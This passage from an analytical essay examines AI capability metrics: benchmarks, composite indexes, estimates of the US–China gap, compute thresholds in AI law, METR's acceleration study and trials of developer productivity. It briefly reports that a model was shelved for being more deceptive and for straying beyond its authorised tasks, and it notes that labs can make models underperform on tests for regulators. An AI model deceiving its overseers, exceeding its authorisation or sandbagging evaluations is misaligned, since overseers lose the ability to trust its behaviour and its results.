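This is the most direct test of a headline capability metric against market prices, and it found no relationship, but it is not a strong test. Bond prices respond far more to wars, inflation and central banks than to any model, and 47 releases is a small sample. The scores came from a leaderboard snapshot of August 2025, so for older models they were not the scores investors saw at launch. The windows covered 15 trading days on either side of each release, and with 47 releases in under three years, an average trading day fell in about two windows. Björkegren allows for this overlap statistically, but has to assume that the effects of different releases simply add up.

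Frequent releases also make it hard to isolate the effect of a single release in customer data. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, found that a model's share of spending on OpenRouter fell by about 23% in the four weeks after a comparable rival came out, but also fell by about 21% in the rare months without such a release. Comparable rivals arrive so often that almost no month is free of their influence, so Zhang and colleagues looked at which models gained the lost share. About four fifths of it went to newer models from other companies.

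Expectations limit every study of this type, because a share price changes only when news differs from what investors already believed. If everyone expects a new model to take first place and it does, the share price does not change, even if investors care a great deal about first place.

### Do customers follow the scores?

A lab's scores could also affect its income more slowly, by influencing which models customers choose. Zhang and colleagues combined many benchmark results into one scale of capability and compared it with use on OpenRouter between February 2024 and May 2026. They controlled for price, speed and the company behind each model. A model one standard deviation more capable had about 15 times the share of use, while halving the price was associated with a share about 1.6 times as large. They warn that the price effect may be understated, because expensive models may have advantages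 that the data don't record.

The link between capability and use was strongest in programming, where a model one standard deviation more capable had about 20 times the share of use. For trivia questions, it had less than twice the share. This makes sense because a slightly weaker model can still answer most trivia questions but may ruin a long programming job.

These results show that benchmark scores, taken together, track something that paying developers want, but not that developers read the scores. Developers who each tried five models and kept the best would produce the same correlation without looking at a leaderboard, and most of the computer scientists whom Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed said they relied on people they trusted. OpenRouter's customers can also switch models unusually easily, by changing one line of code, and large companies with negotiated contracts are mostly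 absent from the data.

A single benchmark can be a poor guide to demand. In the spring of 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 60.4% on a coding test called Aider polyglot, against 72.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and cost more than twice as much per input token. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that developers on OpenRouter still used Claude more. Some of the difference is due to timing. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been available for only about two weeks when the data ended, and its first version on OpenRouter limited each developer's usage. But when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 in February, its new users came mainly from the previous Claude rather than from rival models. Fradkin suggests that developers may value qualities that benchmarks miss, or may have built their tools around one company's models.

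### Analysts, prospectuses and revenue

Financial analysts cite benchmark scores. In June 2026 PitchBook, which sells data on private firms, published *Anthropic* (Rolfes, 2026), a report on whether the company was worth the $965 billion at which investors had valued it. Rolfes rates Anthropic on five qualities, including "moat durability", meaning how well it can keep competitors out. The discussion of that quality opens with SWE-bench Pro, where Claude Opus 4.8 led GPT-5.5 by 69.2% to 58.6%. Rolfes calls this the benchmark most correlated with real coding performance but gives no figure for the correlation. A month later OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken.

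Rolfes argues that Anthropic's real protection against competitors is Claude Code, its coding product, which customers have built into their systems and would find hard to replace. Rolfes writes that "the moat is not the benchmark" and expects a benchmark lead to lose half its value in six to 12 months.

The score also can't change the overall rating much, because moat durability counts for only a fifth of it. Taking a whole point off moat durability would lower Anthropic's rating from 8.2 to 8.0. The valuation uses no benchmarks and depends on whether Anthropic can reach $345–450 billion in revenue by 2030 and keep 40–50% of it after the direct costs of providing the service. If that margin fell below 35%, Rolfes estimates, the company would be worth 70–81% less. Like Sequoia's essay, the report doesn't identify an investment that anyone made because of a capability metric.

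When a company sells shares to the public, investors can sue over false statements in its prospectus, so a capability claim there carries more legal risk than one in a launch post. Anthropic filed its prospectus, a *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) listed ten main points from the filing, on matters such as control of the company, profits, about $800 billion of commitments to buy computing, and the plan to have AI speed up Anthropic's own research. None of the ten is about a benchmark score. The filing does include a different kind of measure, the share of the company's code that Claude writes.

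Investors also reacted to revenue. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion. This was 45% more than in the previous quarter, but growth was slower than usual for the company. Prediction markets lowered its implied value by about 4%. Mowshowitz thinks the drop was small because people already knew that Anthropic's models had lost ground in practical use, and names Opus 4.8 among the versions that users disliked. Opus 4.8 had the ten-point lead on SWE-bench Pro in PitchBook's report, and an investor who relied on that lead would have had no warning of the slowdown. Growth may also have slowed for other reasons, including the season and customers' concerns about how long Anthropic keeps their data.

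### The release that OpenAI shelved

Labs sometimes give up a launch and the chance to publish new scores. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

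Competition for headline scores therefore doesn't determine every release decision. OpenAI gave up little, because GPT-6 Astra had come out that same month with scores close to the maximum on several tests, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in mid-November. A lab well behind its rivals would have given up much more by making the same decision.

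## Composite indexes and the measured gap between American and Chinese models

Composite indexes, which combine many benchmarks into one number, cover more kinds of work than a single test and take longer to saturate. Journalists and forecasters mostly quote two of them, the Epoch Capabilities Index from the research institute Epoch AI and the Intelligence Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Many claims about how many months Chinese models are behind American ones also rely on composite indexes.

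### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins 41 tests

Epoch AI builds its index from 41 benchmarks. Few models have taken all of them, and some tests are far harder than others, so a plain average would favour models that took only the easy ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper by Ho and colleagues behind the index, adapts item-response theory, the exam boards' method that Nguyen and Fithian applied to METR's tasks. In the current version, as Epoch AI describes it, each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

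score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A program estimates every C, D and α at once by fitting them to the recorded scores. Models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks together. If every model tested on both an old benchmark and a new one scored much lower on the new one, the program assigns the new one a higher difficulty. A model tested only on the new benchmark can then still be compared with its predecessors. The calculation ignores release dates, so a rising trend isn't built into it.

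As with Arena scores, only the differences matter, so Epoch sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those two models therefore have no error bars, and every other model gets a 90% interval for its position relative to them.

What one point is worth depends on the benchmark. Epoch gives the example of WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, and the ARC-AGI puzzles, which have the same difficulty (145.4) but different slopes. The first two rows below are Epoch's, and the last two follow from its formula:

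| Index score | Expected on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 169 | 87% | 99.3% |
| 174 | 91% | 99.8% |

Near the middle of each test's curve, one index point adds about two percentage points to a model's score on WeirdML and five on ARC-AGI. At index values of 169 and above, ARC-AGI barely separates models, so the estimate has to come from harder tests. Epoch rates a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%. A new model at the top of the scale could meet that condition and still have a rating that depends on a handful of informative results.

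The formula also assumes that a model which is better at one thing is better at everything. That is roughly true, but in an earlier analysis Epoch found a second pattern in the scores that a single number can't show. Epoch nicknamed it "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models did better on agent tasks and worse on mathematics than their general level would predict.

### The Artificial Analysis average

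The Intelligence Index is much simpler. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 as a weighted average of nine tests in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), each worth 25%. The coding category consists of FrontierCode 2.0 (15%) and Terminal-Bench 4.0 (10%), a test of command-line work. Raschka, who explains the index for programmers, lists Mistral Large 4's category scores as 40.6, 18.9, 13.0 and 31.7. Their average is 26.05, and the model's official total is 26.0.

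Anyone can check Artificial Analysis's weighted sum, but not Epoch's index. However, Artificial Analysis chooses its weights by judgement, while in Epoch's method a test's influence depends on its estimated slope and noise. Artificial Analysis also needs a result on every test. Some of its results depend on the companies it ranks, because models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google grade the largest knowledge-work test. It uses a panel of three to limit any favouritism towards a judge's own family of models.

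A bigger problem with comparing index scores over time is that the tests keep changing. GPT-5.2 led with 51 when version 4.0 replaced three widely used benchmarks, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*. Claude Fable 5 led version 4.1 with 60 in June 2026 (Artificial Analysis, 2026), and Claude Opus 5 led version 4.1.1 with 63 in August (Artificial Analysis, 2026). That 12-point rise reflects both better models and changes to the index. The August update itself raised scores slightly because the new grading was more robust.

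The choice of tests can also reverse a ranking. In May 2026 CAISI (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the US government, published results for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro and several American ones. These are its scores for DeepSeek's model and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with simple averages added:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
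| SWE-bench Verified | 74% | 79% |
| FrontierScience | 74% | 72% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 90% | 91% |
| OTIS-AIME (mathematics) | 97% | 92% |
| PUMaC (mathematics) | 96% | 95% |
| SMT (mathematics) | 96% | 94% |
| **Average of these six** | **87.8%** | **87.2%** |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 44% | 60% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32% | 46% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 63% |
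| **Average of all nine** | **72.1%** | **76.9%** |

DeepSeek's model is slightly ahead across the first six tests but almost five points behind across all nine. Three of the first six are mathematics contests on which both models score near the maximum, so no American model could have shown much of a lead on them. Someone could still defend publishing only those six, since they cover code, science and mathematics.

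### The standings in November 2026

In its newsletter of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, compared with 169 for the previous leader, GPT-6 Astra. Six days later, Epoch reported that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis ranked the same two models highest that week, with Fable 5.2 first.

In September, Epoch estimated that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, a five-point gain takes a little over four months, but Fable 5.2 came out about two months after GPT-6 Astra. If the best score had risen 14 points a year from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025, it would have reached about 167 or 168 by November 2026, so 174 is about five or six months ahead of that trend.

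That is a real departure from the trend if the scores are right, but it rests on very few models, and most of the 41 tests no longer reveal much about those models. Trend estimates also depend on where the line begins. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that Epoch had already identified a switch to a faster trend in early 2024. The forum user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, suggests that an index made of benchmarks may tend to produce straight lines however the underlying ability changes, because researchers build new benchmarks in response to what models can do and labs train models in response to benchmarks. Nobody seems to have tested this.

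### From index points to months behind

Turning a gap in points into a delay takes one division:

months behind = 12 × gap in points / points gained per year

If American models improve by 14 points a year, a Chinese model eight points below the best American one is about seven months behind. If American progress doubled to 28 points a year, the same eight-point gap would equal a lag of three and a half months. The other common method is to look up when an American model first reached the Chinese model's score, which requires no trend line. In January 2026, Epoch used its index to estimate that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

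An eight-point gap on the index can correspond to a large or small gap on an actual test. On WeirdML, when the leader has an index score of 150 and the follower 142, their expected scores are 59% and 43%, a gap of 16 percentage points. When the leader reaches 174 and the follower 166, the expected scores are 91% and 84%, a gap of seven percentage points. A newspaper that tracked the percentages would report that the gap had more than halved, even though the follower was still eight index points behind.

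This matters because the press often quotes the gap as a percentage. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) took its figure from Bloomberg Intelligence, whose analysts put the gap at 9% in May, 6% in June and an average of 10–15% over the previous year. By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put it at around 3%. A test can't become much more saturated in one month, so the June fall probably reflects better Chinese models, and Bloomberg's analysts attributed it to Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 in particular. Saturation could account for more of a decline that lasts a year. The overview of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concluded that the distance between the top American and Chinese models "has closed almost completely". It also warned that progress is outpacing the tests.

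### What CAISI found for DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot

CAISI's main finding on DeepSeek V4 Pro was that it lagged the leading American models by about eight months. DeepSeek's own results had suggested it was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then about two months old. On CAISI's tests it performed like GPT-5, released in August 2025. Both sets of results can be accurate, since CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA score and the disagreement came from tests that DeepSeek's report had left out.

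CAISI also uses item-response theory, but its version gives each question its own difficulty and all questions the same slope. It weights five fields equally (hacking, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics), so three mathematics contests count no more than two science tests. On the resulting scale, as in Elo, a 400-point gap means a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. For a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, these scores predict success rates of about 76% for Opus 4.6 and 93% for GPT-5.5.

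CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (July 2026) gives a shorter delay. Overall, the model, released in June 2026, matched GPT-5.2, which was six months older. In hacking it matched Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, had placed the model's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% on SWE-bench Verified, against 87.1% for Opus 4.8, and 41.7% on PortBench, which CAISI has never published, against 60.7%. Scores on Artificial Analysis's index are consistent with CAISI's overall result. Willison recorded GLM-5.2 at 53 in August, close to the 51 that GPT-5.2 scored on an earlier version of the index.

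Gaps of eight and six months are consistent with Epoch's average of seven. The agreement is reassuring, but it is weaker evidence than two independent estimates would be, because the two organisations use some of the same public tests and similar statistical methods.

CAISI has an interest in the outcome. Its parent agency, NIST, says the President's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models and assess the state of international competition, and describes it as a key part of efforts to advance American leadership in AI. However, CAISI committed to its DeepSeek test suite before it saw the results, and controlled the software and token budgets across models. In the GLM-5.2 study, it used a prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests, without which scores would have been 5–10% lower. But CAISI ran the American models with their outer layer of safeguards switched off, to measure the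 most they could do. This favours the American side, because customers can't buy the models in that form.

The gap was less clear for Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026. That day, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that K3 placed above Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's front-end coding ranking. In Arena's general text ranking, it tied Sol and beat the standard version of Opus 4.8. About a week later, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI published a joint study, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that K3 scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for leading American models, which the study didn't name.

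So K3 was level with the leaders at pleasing Arena's voters but less than half as good at attacking software. Both results are valid, and an index that included both would place K3 somewhere in between, depending on the weights. An estimate of how many months "Chinese AI" is behind has the same problem, because it averages over skills in which the delay may range from nothing to a year. A government worried about cyberattacks needs a different number from a company choosing a web design tool.

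### Index figures in government documents

The Kimi K3 study tested only hacking and was labeled preliminary. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, whose department includes CAISI, nevertheless posted that it showed K3 remained behind America's leading models, without mentioning the study's narrow scope. He also credited American innovators for the country's continued lead in AI.

On 13 August Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, cited the same K3 assessment in a letter to the Commerce Department about CAISI. He also cited a press article on the shrinking gap, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026). In November the Republican chairs of two House committees warned about American companies' use of Chinese models. According to The Record, they reported that companies were adopting the models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise,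 and recommended keeping them out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Chinese models could fit that description while trailing American ones by six months, and the chairs' security concerns would remain even if the gap were a year.

These documents are good evidence that figures on the gap reach officials, but not that the figures change policy, since officials can justify tighter restrictions on China by citing a small gap or a large one they want to keep. Policy has had a clearer effect on measurement, because the Action Plan created a demand for comparisons with Chinese models and CAISI now produces them.

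The International AI Safety Report, written for governments by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, relies on a different capability metric. Its February 2026 edition said that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Half an hour is close to METR's time horizons at 80% success for models from late 2025. It is a more cautious estimate than the five-hour figure the press preferred, which came from the 50% level. The report also warned that pre-release test results do not reliably predict what a model will do in use.

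### Why AI laws count computation

Most AI laws set their thresholds by the amount of computation used in training, rather than by any of the many available capability metrics. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts extra duties on general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and presumes that a model does so if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. California's 2025 law on frontier models uses a threshold of 10²⁶.

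A standard estimate of training computation is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where the parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion of them, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the European limit.

This number has practical advantages over a test score. A lab knows it before training starts, so the Act requires notice within two weeks of the lab learning that a model will exceed the limit. A test score isn't available until the model exists. Tests also become outdated, and private organisations revise them. If a legislature had written "50 points on the Intelligence Index" into law at the start of 2026, Artificial Analysis would have changed the meaning of the law several times by December. A lab would also want a high score for its customers and a low one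 for the regulator, and it is easy to make a model do worse on a test.

Training computation is still only an imperfect proxy for capability. DeepSeek reported that V3, the base of its R1 model, used 37 billion parameters for each of 14.8 trillion training tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European limit. DeepSeek then used little extra computing to turn V3 into R1, a rival to OpenAI's o1. The limit also excludes computation used after a model's release, such as o3's 1,024 attempts at each ARC puzzle.

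The Act deals with this by treating the limit as a first filter. A lab whose model exceeds it can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below it as a systemic risk. Benchmark results are among the criteria the Commission may consider, but an official has to weigh them, and no single number is decisive.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A composite index also provided the main number in the most detailed outside study of whether AI is speeding up its own development. A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff studied the question at Anthropic for 11 weeks from 12 August 2026. The team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR received free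 use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

The number comes from the AECI, Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. *Epoch AI*, an online digest of Anthropic's documentation, says the AECI copies Epoch's method and applies it to around 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results connect the internal tests to the public ones, so an AECI score can't be compared with an Epoch score. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index also gives more weight to coding and agent tasks, while Epoch's gives more to mathematics.

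METR estimated that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 until then, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks was "around twice" the old rate, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 for the estimate, depending on how METR handled the benchmarks, and a figure of 1.4 when METR included other labs' models. METR offered two explanations for the 1.4 figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was and mean that 1.9 is too high. Or other labs may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make the 1.4 figure less relevant to Anthropic.

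dprkay redrew METR's chart with several other trend lines. If the powerful Mythos models caused a one-time jump and progress then continued at a new pace, that pace is 1.6 or 1.7 times the old one. dprkay still thinks METR is probably right about a doubling, but suspects that it is recent and that the rate for much of 2026 was closer to 1.5. With error bars this wide, the data fit either account.

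METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration. It guessed, far more tentatively, that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, and it thought other factors mattered more in late 2025. Hiring could be one of them, since two of the 11 researchers METR quotes mentioned it.

Outsiders can't investigate much further, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public. METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, and quotes Anthropic's reason, that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". That is a plausible commercial motive, and the agreement at least let METR disclose the redactions. But one researcher's favoured explanation of the data appears only as a redacted non-AI factor, as dprkay noticed, so readers can see that a rival explanation exists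 but can't judge it.

The result mattered beyond the *AI 2027* forecasts that it helped to bring forward. According to a summary in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story in Scripps News, Anthropic was developing its systems "around twice as quickly" as a year before. The summary gave no range and did not mention well-specified tasks. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

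## The developer trial and the labs' figures on their own work

Benchmark scores and time horizons led many people to expect that AI would save programmers a lot of time. METR tested this in the first half of 2025, while its time-horizon chart was spreading, and found that AI tools made a group of experienced developers slower. In 2026 the labs began publishing figures on how much of their own research and coding AI does. As with benchmark scores and time horizons, it is unclear how well these figures reflect the actual work.

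### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes METR's randomised trial with 16 programmers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real repairs and improvements to make, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid the developers $150 an hour. They reported their own times for a total of 246 tasks, which took two hours on average.

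The developers had to define each task before the coin flip, so AI couldn't make them look more productive by splitting the work into smaller pieces or padding the code. The main result is the percentage change in time:

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1

The trial gave an S of +19%. The table applies this result and the various forecasts to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI:

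| Source of the estimate | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Developers' forecast before the work | 76 |
| Developers' belief after the study | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

The confidence interval for the measured figure runs from 102 to 139 minutes, so the slowdown could be very small or large. The developers' mistake about their own work is harder to dismiss. After weeks or months of doing these tasks with and without AI, they still thought it had saved them a fifth of their time.

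Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the result, including the projects' high quality standards and the developers' limited experience with the tools (only 44% had used Cursor before). They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and no clear evidence either way on the other ten. They think the experiment's design is unlikely to be the main cause. They also say the result doesn't show that AI is useless in other settings or that later models wouldn't speed up the same developers.

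The slowdown conflicts less with METR's own chart than it seems to. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% time horizon of 59 minutes is based on how long tasks take people who don't know the code, and METR's maintainers had worked 5 to 18 times faster than such people. If the same ratio holds for these projects, a task that takes one of the 16 developers two hours would take an outsider 10 to 36 hours, far beyond what the model could usually do. Someone who had read only that AI could do "one-hour tasks" would have expected it to help these developers more.

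### From a 19% slowdown to a 20% speedup

The 19% slowdown soon became a headline number itself. It was short and surprising, and people repeated it without its confidence interval or the description of the developers. AI sceptics seized on it as proof that AI coding was mostly hype, according to the New York Times article in The Star. METR had seen this risk, and in a note on how it communicates its research, METR (2025) wrote that "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" was a much more robust takeaway than "AI slows down developers". The second claim seems to have spread further.

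METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that AI had cut the returning developers' time by 18%, with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For the new developers the saving was 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, and both intervals include zero. METR thinks developers were probably faster with AI by then, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

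The trial broke down because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, perhaps also because METR had cut the pay to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Others ran several agents at once and couldn't say how long any one task had taken.

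If developers withhold the tasks that AI speeds up most, the trial can miss most of the time saved. Suppose a developer withholds tasks that make up 30% of their normal working time, and AI would halve the time for those tasks and cut the time for the rest by 4%. AI would save 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 4%, or about 18%, of their working time, but the trial would measure 4%. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound.

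In April the Times wrote that METR now estimated the real effect as "probably a speedup of about 20%". The newspaper got the direction right but gave a firmer number than METR had claimed. The 18% figure comes from ten people, and weighting the two groups by size gives a saving of only about 6%. A forum post, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reaches 20%, but only with assumptions its writer chose to favour high speedups. The blog post *METR’s developer productivity research* (2026) warns about similar claims of an 18% boost.

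The correction also reached people late. In *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*, a blogger recalls that the first result "was all over the place" and says he had only just found METR's February update.

METR also ran a survey in May 2026, in which the median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast and raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2 (METR, 2026). Respondents put the gain in value for March 2025 at a factor of 1.3, although the first trial had measured a slowdown in the same period. Both results can be right, because the trial involved different people and measured speed rather than value. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, which METR attributes to their knowledge of the earlier gap between what developers believed and what the trial measured.

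### What OpenAI counts

OpenAI has published more about its models' work inside the company than any other lab. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition sets no success rate. Gear Live (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had chosen and defined the goal, measured its own progress and graded itself.

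The most widely repeated figure from that post was 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. It counts the hours agents run, so four agents running side by side for eight hours make four workdays, whatever they produce. An agent that took longer over the same task would raise the figure. Popular AI (2026) explains in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* that the figure therefore doesn't mean research has become three times faster. OpenAI repeated it for customers in *The work now within reach*. By October, agents were running for 5.7 workdays a day per researcher.

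Success rates are more informative. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* post (18 November 2026) groups the tasks that researchers gave to agents by how long a person would need to do them. The first two rows of the table below show the share that agents completed without human intervention, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The last two rows apply METR's formula to those shares, using the geometric midpoint of each group's range (2.8 and 5.7 hours) as the length of its typical task.

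| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon more than doubled in seven months, a doubling time of about five months, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. Each trend rests on only two points, and the 80% figures lie outside the range of the data. Still, someone could quote the 50% horizon to show that progress inside OpenAI is fast, or the 80% horizon to show that it is slow.

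OpenAI chose the rating method itself. In September it used an AI classifier to judge whether an agent had succeeded, and it left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. If 40 tasks in 100 succeed, 40 fail and 20 are uncertain, the published success rate is 50%, though the true rate could be from 40% to 60%. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison. Outsiders can't see the tasks, so they can't repeat the classification.

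OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate, which could greatly affect the overall success rate. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of requests to monitor training runs but only 25% of requests to write code for running and serving models. If requests were split between only these two jobs and monitoring's share grew from 10% to 40%, the overall success rate would rise from 30% to 47% with no improvement in the model. OpenAI reported in its September post that a larger share of agents' output was going to monitoring, but also that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks, which would lower success rates.

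The press again reported the figures less carefully. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) wrote in TechRadar that agents "fail 75% of complex inference coding tasks". But the remaining 25% counts only tasks that agents completed without help, and they may have completed some of the 75% after a person stepped in. In September OpenAI had reported that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. TechRadar also wrote of researchers "burning up to $23,000 a day". That figure is the 90th percentile, not the maximum, and it is based on OpenAI's public prices, not what the computing costs OpenAI.

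The November post also contains softer evidence. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes a survey of 101 people, in which the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months' access to frontier agents. The trade was hypothetical, and METR's first trial gives reason to distrust people's beliefs about their own speedup. In interviews, researchers still complained about the agents' judgment and about "AI slop".

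### Google's figures and Naam's ratios

Google published comparable data in October with its Gemini 4 Argon model. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, although AI is automating some parts of it while people remain involved. Google had a different incentive from OpenAI, which was announcing that it had met a goal. In a safety report, a finding of strong acceleration would presumably count against the model.

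Naam used both companies' data to test the time-horizon forecasts. At 80% success, the horizon METR's method would give for OpenAI's model is 33 times the horizon in OpenAI's own work, and the ratio for Google is 41. The corresponding ratios for the *AI 2027* scenario are 111 and 114. Naam puts the horizon of the best model available on 1 September at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's in-house figure and 177 times Google's. The in-house horizons are therefore about 12 minutes for OpenAI, close to the 16 minutes implied by its success rates, and about nine minutes for Google.

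Naam estimates the long horizons from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, assuming that horizons still relate to scores as they did for earlier models. The 26.7-hour estimate looks too high. In November the leading models' measured 50% horizon was about 40 hours, and Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was about an eleventh of its 50% horizon. If the same ratio applies to the leading models, their 80% horizon would be about 3.7 hours, which is still some 18 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

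Naam responds to three objections in an addendum. One is that the index may not be the ideal measure, an objection that the check above partly supports. Another is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. That can't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, because they compare each company's models only with its own. It could matter for forecasts, but at Epoch AI's estimated pace, Anthropic's five-point lead on the index in early November equaled only about four months of progress, or little more than one doubling of the horizon.

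The objection about impossible tasks is much more serious. Researchers sometimes ask for things that nobody could deliver, such as a fix for a fault that lies elsewhere. Suppose 10% of requests at every length are impossible. A model then has to succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, and on a success curve as flat as Opus 4.5's, this cuts its 80% horizon to less than a third. If 17.5% are impossible, it needs 97%, and the 80% horizon falls to about one thirty-fifth, which would account for the whole OpenAI ratio. The 50% horizon would only halve. A share that high is plausible, since OpenAI's auditors found material faults in at least 16% of SWE-bench Verified, which people had already checked by hand.

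The time estimates may also be measured differently. If OpenAI's estimates refer to a researcher who knows the company's code, the 50% horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes would correspond to between 11 hours and 40 hours (METR's working week) for an outsider, based on METR's finding that outsiders take 5 to 18 times as long.

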